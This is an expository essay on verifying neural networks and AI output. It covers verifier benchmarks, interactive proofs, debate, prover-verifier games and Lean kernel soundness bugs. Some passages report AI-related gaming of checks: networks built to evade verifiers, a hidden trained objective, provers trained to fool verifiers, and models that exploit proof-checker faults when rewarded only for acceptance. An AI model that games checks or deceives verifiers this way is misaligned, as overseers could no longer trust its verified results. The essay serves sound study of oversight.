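The benchmark may also miss false acceptances, because nobody knows the right answer for most instances, and an acceptance counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer instances. This may be a real advance or a fault in the tool, and it's hard to tell which from the benchmark because its designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples.

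SobolBox is a clearer example of why a good score doesn't show that a tool proves anything. It tries many inputs, estimates the range of outputs from them, and accepts if the range looks safe. Its developer describes these acceptances as unsound, yet the tool received full marks for 204 of them, and the competition recorded only two of its results as incorrect.

One remedy is to design benchmarks that can expose wrong answers. One benchmark encodes logic puzzles as networks, so that the organisers know every answer in advance, and another hides counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN's only recorded error was on the second benchmark. The other remedy is to require a certificate for each answer. VNN-COMP already requires a counterexample for each rejection, and its organisers hope eventually to require a proof for each acceptance. Proofs would be particularly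 useful for Vibecheck, which came second with no recorded errors. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and there would be less need to trust that code if a separate program could check its proofs.

### From the analysed model to the running system

A tool's acceptance shows that a running system meets its specification only if the tool is sound, the model it analysed matches the system, and the system's surroundings behave as the analysis assumed.

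Arithmetic is a common source of mismatch. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the search function in Java's standard library could fail on lists of more than about a billion items. The function found the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum. This is correct for mathematical integers, but the sum could exceed the largest number the variable could hold. A proof that assumed unlimited integers would not have revealed the error.

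Neural networks have a similar problem with fractions. Computers store these as floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. With exact arithmetic, both give 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to show that two network verifiers were unsound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a deployed network's output may fall outside a verifier's bounds even if the verifier accounts for rounding in its own calculations. Those bounds are correct for exact arithmetic, which the deployed network doesn't use. To demonstrate this, they built networks that detect features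 of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A network could do this with the sum above, by using the 0 or 1 as a switch.

These networks were built to deceive, much like Volkswagen's software. An honestly trained network is much less likely to contain such a switch, though rounding could still matter when an output lies very close to a limit. But the result is serious for a network from an untrusted supplier. A verifier would have to cover every order of operations that the deployed hardware might use, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder computationally.

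VNN-COMP had the same problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions tolerated small violations of the stated limits, so one tool could prove a requirement while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules. The organisers now run each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts still depend on the choice of software.

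Sometimes the analysed model differs from the real system by design. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, tools check whether a controller keeps a quadrotor drone stable, but they analyse a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion instead of the drone itself. Another benchmark covers networks that help databases find records. The real design uses several networks in a tree, which many tools can't handle, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace them. In both cases a proof applies to the substitute, and someone has to show separately that the substitute is close enough to the original.

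Assumptions about a system's surroundings are harder to check, because they aren't in the code. A proof of local robustness may cover every image that differs from a photograph of a road sign by at most one brightness step per pixel, but not a photograph of the same sign in the rain or with a sticker on it.

### Large models and interpretability

For large language models, developers can't yet obtain even this kind of guarantee for the requirements that matter most. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, and points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs. Randomness alone wouldn't rule out a proof, since a verifier could cover every random choice just as it covers every input. The models' size and the lack of a formal specification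 are greater obstacles. A requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon" is harder to write as a formula than "no pixel changes by more than one step".

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model's internal activity represents. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers. This was evidence that the pattern influenced the output and didn't merely accompany it.

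Such methods can help find faults. In a 2025 exercise, also at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a language model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only question the model did not. The exercise doesn't show how much of this success was due to interpretability, because the training data also contained clues.

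These methods can't yet justify accepting a system. If researchers look for a pattern that represents deception and find none, the model may still represent deception in a form that their method misses. The label they give a pattern is also a hypothesis, based on the examples they have looked at. Interpretability gives a tester more to observe, but still only a sample.

For much smaller networks, some explanations come with a proof. Boumazouza and colleagues look for a set of pixels that fixes a classifier's decision, so that if those pixels keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the label. They have done this for a network that classifies 32-by-32-pixel images.

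Their method can't simply test the pixels one at a time. Suppose a network recognises a digit if at least one of two pixels is dark, and both are dark. Lightening either pixel alone makes no difference, so each seems irrelevant, but lightening both changes the decision. Researchers who switch off the parts of a large model one by one can also wrongly conclude that two parts are irrelevant when each is a backup for the other.

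## What can a weak verifier establish with help from a stronger prover it does not trust?

Program analysers do most of the searching themselves, and return "unknown" when the search takes too long. A weak verifier can leave the search to a stronger prover and check only what the prover sends. The simplest case is a certificate, such as the factors 89 and 97 for the claim that 8,633 is not prime. Complexity theorists have found that a verifier limited to polynomial time can settle much harder questions if it can also make random choices, question the prover, or prevent two provers from communicating with each other.

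| What the verifier can do | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| Read one certificate | NP: "yes" answers have a short certificate |
| Toss coins and question one prover | PSPACE: a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can find the answer, given unlimited time |
| Toss coins and question two provers who can't confer | NEXP: "yes" answers have a certificate, which may be exponentially long |
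| Toss coins and read a few bits of a specially written proof | NP again, but with hardly any reading |

### Questions the prover can't predict

Asking the prover questions doesn't help a verifier that makes no random choices, because the prover could work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation as one certificate. Such a verifier is still limited to NP. *iSMC* (2026), which presents a model checker that certifies its results interactively, also states that interaction helps only when the verifier is probabilistic.

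The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming. To show that they aren't, the prover has to rule out every renaming, and 20 points have about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every non-isomorphic pair, but the prover can convince the verifier by answering its questions.

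1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph it came from.
4. The verifier rejects if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell which one was renamed. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A cheating prover passes one round half the time, and all 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million.

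A weak verifier can check a claim with help from a stronger prover it does not trust through an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a definition in which an honest prover must convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with low probability. The verifier is therefore not strictly sound, but more rounds can make its chance of error arbitrarily small. The bound on false acceptance holds for every false claim and every prover, whereas a test suite's false acceptance rate is an average.

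### Checking a sum without adding it up

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a very long sum. For a small example, let g = x + y + xy. The prover claims that g adds up to 5 over the four combinations of x and y in {0, 1}. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers return to 0 after 100.

1. The prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1) and sends the result, 3X + 1. The verifier tries X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 and 4, and confirms that they add up to 5.
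2. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and sends it. Since 3X + 1 is 10 at X = 3, the prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 10.
3. The prover sends g(3, Y), which is 4Y + 3. The verifier tries Y = 0 and Y = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5. The prover's last message gives 23 at Y = 5, and the verifier calculates g(3, 5) = 3 + 5 + 15 = 23 for itself. The two agree, so it accepts.

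Suppose the prover claims instead that the sum is 6. The true first message, 3X + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different one, such as 4X + 1. Two different expressions of this form agree for at most one value of X, so the false message gives the right value for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. For any other number, the prover has to defend a new false claim. At X = 3, 4X + 1 is 13, but the true value is 10. The second round gives the prover one more chance in 101, and the verifier then catches any remaining false claim by calculating g itself. The prover therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

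The verifier could add four terms without a prover, but with 100 variables the sum would have about 10^30 terms, and the protocol would still take only 100 rounds. A larger prime than 101 would also reduce the chance of error. With a prime near 2^127, that chance would be below one in 10^36, provided that g contains no squares or higher powers. The prime must also be larger than any value the sum could take, because different values can be equal modulo a smaller prime, as 5 and 106 are modulo 101.

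The protocol fails if the prover can predict the random numbers. A prover who knew that the first would be 3 could claim a sum of 6 and send 23X + 42. This passes the first check, because 42 + 65 = 107, which is 6 modulo 101. At X = 3 it gives 111, which is 10 modulo 101, the correct value. The prover could then answer honestly to the end, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

The numbers need to stay secret only until the prover has sent its message. Sum-check is a public-coin protocol, which *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines as one in which the verifier chooses each of its messages uniformly at random from some set. The graph protocol depends on a coin that stays hidden, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that a public-coin protocol with at most two more rounds can replace any protocol that relies on hidden coins.

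A prover can replace the live verifier with a formula that calculates each random-looking number from the messages so far. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies sum-check to the calculations of a transformer, warns that each number must depend on the entire preceding conversation. Changing a message then changes the number, so the prover can't choose a message to fit a number it already knows. But it can try many messages in private until one produces a number that lets a false claim pass, so an error bound of 2/101 would be useless. The prime has to be large enough that even billions of attempts would almost certainly fail.

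Sum-check can also be used to prove claims about logical formulas. Any logical formula can be written as a polynomial by using 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "a and b" becomes ab and "not a" becomes 1 − a. Adding up the polynomial's values over every assignment of 0 and 1 to its variables counts the ways to make the formula true. A prover can therefore show that a formula is never true by proving that this count is zero, even though nobody knows a short certificate for that in general.

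Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover, because a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best prover's chance of success. IP, the class of problems with such proofs, therefore equals PSPACE.

### Two provers and spot checks

A verifier can establish more by questioning two provers separately. Suppose two provers claim to know how to colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the countries on both sides. It asks the second prover for the colour of just one of those countries, also picked at random. It rejects the claim if the first prover gives both countries the same colour or if the two provers disagree.

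The second prover hears about only one country at a time, so its answers define a single colouring of the map. If no valid colouring exists, this one must give the same colour to two countries that share a border. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, so it contradicts the second prover on at least one of the countries. There is at least an even chance that the verifier asked the second prover about that country. A single prover who heard both questions could avoid the contradiction by inventing new colours for each border.

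On a map with 1,000 borders, this check might catch a lie only once in 2,000 rounds. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund did far better with algebra similar to sum-check's. They proved in 1991 that two provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, even though the certificate may be far too long for the verifier to read. The class of problems with multi-prover proofs, MIP, equals NEXP. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they must not communicate once the questions begin.

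The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof") applies the same idea to a written proof. A prover can rewrite any NP certificate so that a verifier needs to read only a few bits at random places, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and it accepts any supposed proof of a false claim at most half the time. The prover has to fix the whole proof before the verifier picks which bits to read.

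The rewriting is essential because an error in an ordinary proof can be confined to one line. If a proof has 10,000 lines and one is wrong, a referee who reads 100 lines at random has a 1% chance of finding it. In the rewritten form, any purported proof of a false claim has inconsistencies in a large share of the places the verifier might check.

The PCP theorem bounds only the false acceptance rate. It doesn't give the probability that a claim is true, which Yampolskiy's probabilistic verifier is supposed to produce.

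### Proofs that convince only one person

A verifier that follows the rules of the graph protocol learns only that the two graphs are different, because it already knows the right answer to each question it asks. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph it got elsewhere, and the prover's answer might reveal which of the two it matches. The prover's knowledge is therefore safe only with what Yampolskiy calls an honest verifier. He contrasts this with protocols for an untrusted verifier, which don't assume the verifier is honest.

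A zero-knowledge proof prevents any verifier, honest or not, from learning anything except that the claim is true. Formally, for every verifier there must be a simulator, a program about as weak as the verifier, that can produce the same conversations with almost the same probabilities without the prover's help. The verifier could therefore have written the conversation itself, so it gains no other information from talking to the prover.

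Suppose a prover knows a renaming that turns graph A into graph B and wants to prove this without revealing it. The prover sends C, a randomly renamed copy of A. The verifier tosses a coin to choose A or B and asks for a renaming that turns the chosen graph into C. If no renaming turned A into B, C could match at most one of them, so a cheating prover would fail at least half the time. But each answer alone is a random renaming, and a simulator can produce the same exchange by choosing A or B first and then randomly renaming that graph to make C.

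The same trick explains why a record of the conversation convinces only the verifier, while an NP certificate convinces everyone who sees it. Only the person who tossed the coins knows whether the verifier chose each question after seeing C, or whether someone chose the question first and made C to fit.

A prover can use a designated-verifier proof to convince one particular person and nobody else. Suppose a company wants to confirm an offer to Vera without letting her use the confirmation to get a better price elsewhere. It can prove the statement "either this offer is genuine or the writer of this proof knows Vera's secret key". Vera knows that nobody else has her key, so she is convinced that the offer is genuine. Anyone she shows the proof to can't rule out that she wrote it herself. Such a proof would be useless for a public audit, because other people need to be able to rely on the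 verdict.

### Debate

In all these protocols, the verifier is a short program that runs an exactly specified check. AI safety researchers hope that people or weak models could check stronger models in a similar way, on questions that nobody can write down exactly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner.

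Counting primes illustrates this. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100. She also has to give the number in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after 100 steps only one number is left. The judge then only has to test whether that number is prime.

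Like sum-check, debate reduces a huge claim to one small calculation, but it relies on Bob rather than random numbers to expose a lie. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE without using randomness. They present this only as an analogy for real debates. Their proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

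Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not fake pixels, which matters because, as Irving and colleagues point out, a debate about how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

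Perfect play is a demanding assumption. Bob may have good reason to doubt Alice's total but be unable to count the primes in either half, so he can't tell which half is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits Beth Barnes with identifying this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. If both debaters have the same limited computing power, the dishonest one can break a false claim into so many steps that the honest one can't find the mistake, despite knowing there is one.

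*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore requires that the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, a judge can then, under suitable assumptions, verify any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of appeals to human judgement. But the method covers a narrower class of problems than the original.

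*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extends debate to more of the problems that debaters can break into parts. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, without finding the flaw. This requires a stability condition, which roughly means that small errors in these estimates must not change the final answer. Arguments with a thousand steps that all have to be right, like many mathematical proofs, fit this condition badly.

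### Does debate help in practice?

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews the earlier results. When the debaters can read a passage that the judge can't see, debate can beat consultancy because it brings out evidence from the passage. The gains are smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. The comparison can also be unfair to consultancy, because some experiments make the consultant defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. In the paper's own experiments, on problems with checkable answers, debate does better than both consultancy and simply showing the judge the answer.

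*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, based on five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 with language models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% in one comparison (p = 0.044), but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% in another (p = 0.068).

Neither figure is strong evidence by itself. If a method had no effect, forty comparisons would still produce about two p-values below 0.05 by chance. The researchers also stress that a judge may already know the right answer, so an experiment needs to measure what judges believed before the debate. Still, the results suggest that a protocol that helps one judge may mislead another.

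*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) bears on whether lying is a handicap. It measured what models believed and then let them choose which side to defend. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, as Irving and colleagues would hope, but the questions were subjective and had no correct answers. A model that sincerely believes something false might have the same advantage.

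### Models that prove their answers

A developer can also train a model to supply proofs to a verifier that a person wrote. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, did this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides −1 × 84 + 3 × 30, which is 6, so none is larger than 6.

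They trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and the steps leading to them | 98.6% | 96.0% |

This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the model does and whatever numbers the user enters. The model and the numbers affect only the share of answers that have an accepted proof. Amit and colleagues stress this difference because a user can't tell from an average accuracy of 99.8% whether a particular answer is right.

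The experiment is a modest test of interactive proofs, since the verifier sends no queries and the proof is an ordinary NP certificate. The method also requires writing a sound verifier and, in its current form, training a separate model for each task.

### Training the verifier as well

When nobody can write the verifier, researchers have tried training it together with the prover. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced one way to do this in 2021, called a prover-verifier game. The verifier is rewarded for reaching the right verdict, and the prover for convincing the verifier. The researchers hope that once neither can do better by changing its own behaviour, the two will form a valid proof system.

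Hammond and Adam-Day proved that this hope can fail in the original game, in which the prover sends a single message. A stable outcome of that game may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They designed a version with several rounds of questions in which stable outcomes and valid proof systems do correspond, but only if the verifier minimises its error on the worst possible input, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error.

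They tested several protocols on two tasks. The first was to recognise isomorphic graphs of about ten points. Verifiers that questioned one prover over several rounds learned to do this almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. The advantage of a helpful prover over one that sent random messages was largest for verifiers too weak to solve the task alone.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program meets a description in English. GPT-4o-mini had inserted subtle bugs into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also tried a training method meant to stop verifiers from rejecting too often. It made the verifier trained alone much more accurate but barely changed the protocols'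 average accuracy, so some of the 11% improvement may have come from a poorly trained baseline.

Both models are old, and a test with current ones could turn out differently. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety. They also note that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might work on people.

Such games can also make solutions easier for people to follow. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used the original game in 2024 and found that the verifier became harder to fool during training and the helpful prover became more accurate. But a model may lose some accuracy when its solutions must also be easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model, a translator, to turn its solution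 into a checkable one with the same answer. A "sneaky" translator tries to pass off wrong answers as correct, which trains the verifier to catch them.

### Where trained systems depart from the theorems

The theorems assume an exact specification. The sum-check verifier can calculate g itself, but a verifier that reads a description in English has to decide what the description means. In a debate, the judge's decision takes the place of the specification. If the judge reliably prefers a particular false answer, perfect play leads to that answer, however many rounds there are.

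The narrower question of what a model has computed does have an exact specification. With the protocol in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, a company could prove that it ran the agreed model and not a cheaper one. The verifier starts with a claim about the output and reduces it, layer by layer, to a claim about the input, without computing the layers in between. But the proof shows only that the output came from that model, which may still have given a wrong or harmful answer.

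Amit and colleagues note that a proof system is sound only as long as the prover doesn't know the verifier's questions in advance. A trained verifier writes its own questions, and a prover trained against it over thousands of rounds may learn which ones it tends to ask. Developers could have the verifier draw its questions at random from a large set, but someone would have to show that the set exposes every false claim, as the proof of sum-check does for its questions.

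The verifier must also carry out its checks correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. A language model may misjudge a step, and repeating the check may not help. If a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each round, independently of the other rounds, its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. But a verifier that lacks the knowledge to see the flaw is likely to miss it every time.

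*Trust but Verify* (2026) reports what looks like this failure on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. The answers the verifier accepted were hardly more likely to be right than those it rejected.

Finally, the theorem about two provers requires them to be isolated from each other. They can be two copies of one model, because the theorem allows the provers to prepare together. But neither may learn what the verifier has asked the other, so they can't share a memory, a file system or a network connection while they answer. In a debate, both sides see everything, and the judge is protected because they aim for opposite verdicts. If both copies favored the same false answer, neither would point out the error.

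## Who checks the proof checker?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used examples. All three are large programs, but in each, a small part called the kernel decides whether a proof is correct. The search tools that help people find proofs, and any language models that write them, are untrusted provers.

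Lean's kernel relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and programs. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. When someone applies this function, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of P, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't pass text to a function that expects a number. A long proof combines many such steps, so the kernel needs rules for only a few kinds of step.

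A bug in a search tool is mostly harmless because the kernel rejects the bad proofs the tool produces. A bug in the kernel can be disastrous because it may let through a proof of False, a statement that has no proof in a consistent theory and from which every other statement follows. A kernel that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept a proof of anything.

### What else has to be right

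The kernel is only part of the trusted base. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that Lean's kernel doesn't cover: added axioms, shortcuts, and whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind.

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third covers cases where different expressions stand for the same object, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. An author can add more axioms, even the theorem to be proved, and the kernel will accept them. Readers can easily find these additions because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

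The list of axioms also shows when a proof has taken a shortcut. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code instead of having the kernel do a calculation, which is faster but adds the compiler to the trusted base. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a function for cutting up text that returned an empty text in one version and a non-empty text in the other, the two versions being its compiled code and its logical definition. Combining the two results gave a "proof" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, and the list of axioms included an extra one for the compiled calculation.

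No list can show that a definition or a theorem's statement is wrong. If a file defines "prime" so that 9 is prime, the kernel will check theorems about those numbers as strictly as it would under the correct definition.

Lean's official kernel also depends on a runtime (the code that manages memory while a program runs), an arithmetic library, a compiler, an operating system and a processor. How people run the kernel matters too, because a Lean file can contain programs that run in the same process as the kernel and may interfere with it. For proofs from a possibly dishonest author, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which checks an exported copy of the proof.

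When the theorem is about a program, the trusted base includes whatever connects that program to the one people run. Slides by Lean's developers describe SampCert, a set of verified privacy routines that Amazon has deployed. A custom tool extracts the running code from the proofs, so users must trust that tool but not Lean's compiler. A tester attacked another program, which had machine-checked Lean proofs, and found two faults that the proofs didn't cover. One came from a missing requirement, and the other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assume is correct.

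### Proofs of False in 2026

An exercise in 2026 used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for faults in proof assistants. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, though Lean's record soon looked less impressive.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had not checked one kind of definition for undefined variables. Only a malicious program running in the same process could exploit this, and such a program already had cruder ways to interfere, so users of comparator were safe.

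Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that the halving-and-tripling program described earlier reaches 1 from every starting number. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report, and they warned in that day's release note (Lean, 2026) that the fault also affected comparator.

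skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from the Lean developers' account of how the proof got past both kernels. When one data type is built from another, Lean's kernel creates an auxiliary type to work with. The kernel dropped arguments that the data type never used, so it never checked them. nanoda did check those arguments, but an older version had a different fault. When a proof took one component out of a larger object, that version didn't check that the proof had named the right type of object. The old nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel skipped.

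nanoda's fault had been reported by someone else and repaired a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the earlier report. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the fault in Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists all versions of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. If so, the bug was probably already there when the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing. Brossard also quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

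The 10 August release notes from Lean (2026) list five soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five could have caused comparator to accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an independent checker. Later that month the developers fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. The September notes from Lean (2026) explain what went wrong.

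- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and its test sometimes misses an equality. The kernel stored positive answers in groups, so that if it had found a = b and b = c, it would also answer that a = c. This made its answer depend on what it had been asked before, and two parts of one definition could end up disagreeing.
- A function that decides whether an expression is a statement answered "no" when it couldn't tell, instead of rejecting the expression. As a result, the kernel skipped a later check.
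- The runtime counts how many times each object is in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this count could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data.

The table compares these faults with the one behind the Collatz disproof.

| Fault in Lean's official kernel or runtime | Did nanoda catch it? | Did lean4lean have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Yes, but an older version had another fault that the disproof also exploited | Yes |
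| Stored equality answers | Yes | Not reported |
| "No" instead of a rejection | No, it had the same fault | The developers believe not |
| Overflowing count | Not affected | Not reported |

Lean's arithmetic library was another weak point. Versions of the library before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2, according to the August notes from Lean (2026).

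Lean's developers therefore fixed eight soundness faults in the month from 22 July, counting those in the code around the kernel. That is one more than the exercise found in Rocq, but the counts don't show which system is safer, since both depend on how hard people looked and which models they used. Such faults are not new. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

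Lean's kernel contains rules for complicated data types, including those that the Collatz disproof exploited. In Isabelle's main logic, a separate tool builds such types from simpler definitions and proves the properties they need. If that tool makes a mistake, the kernel should reject its proof. A smaller kernel leaves less room for faults, but proofs may take longer to build and check.

Ordinary source code would not trigger any of Selsam's three faults, so the kernel's false acceptance rate was probably still close to zero for a mathematician who makes honest mistakes. The danger comes from a prover that searches for faults. A language model may do this without being told to cheat if it is rewarded only for proofs that the kernel accepts.

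Developers can also test a checker. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page records that this experimental checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs in a public collection and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. The invalid proofs aren't a random sample of what the checker will face, because they are mostly useful for catching known faults and an attacker will look for new ones. Even if they were a random sample, 49 correct rejections would only put the 95% upper bound on the checker's false acceptance rate at about 6%.

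One advantage of a proof assistant over a human referee is that, after a mistake, the full proof still exists and anyone can run it through a repaired kernel. Brossard recommends doing this for important proofs.

### When the formal proof isn't the written one

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The company released a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean. Mathematicians believed that the proof was correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

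It was natural to assume that the Lean code confirmed the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that it doesn't. They begin with a much simpler example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

ChatGPT was given a wrong proof, which factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true, but the argument the model was supposed to translate was still wrong.

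They then compared two passages of OpenAI's paper with the nearest Lean theorems. In one, the paper claims that controlling m derivatives of a certain solution requires m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it proves less. The other passage gives a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version has an extra term that depends on how steeply the velocity changes, and its proof uses a different argument.

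Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If that is right, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

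The mismatch arises because a model that keeps revising a formal proof until Lean accepts it isn't rewarded for preserving the original argument. When the original is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't be enough to confirm that the two arguments match, because someone would still have to check the translation.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. Like the impossibility results discussed earlier, this claim concerns an unlimited range of cases. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as Bastounis and colleagues did, although they found the work slow and delicate.

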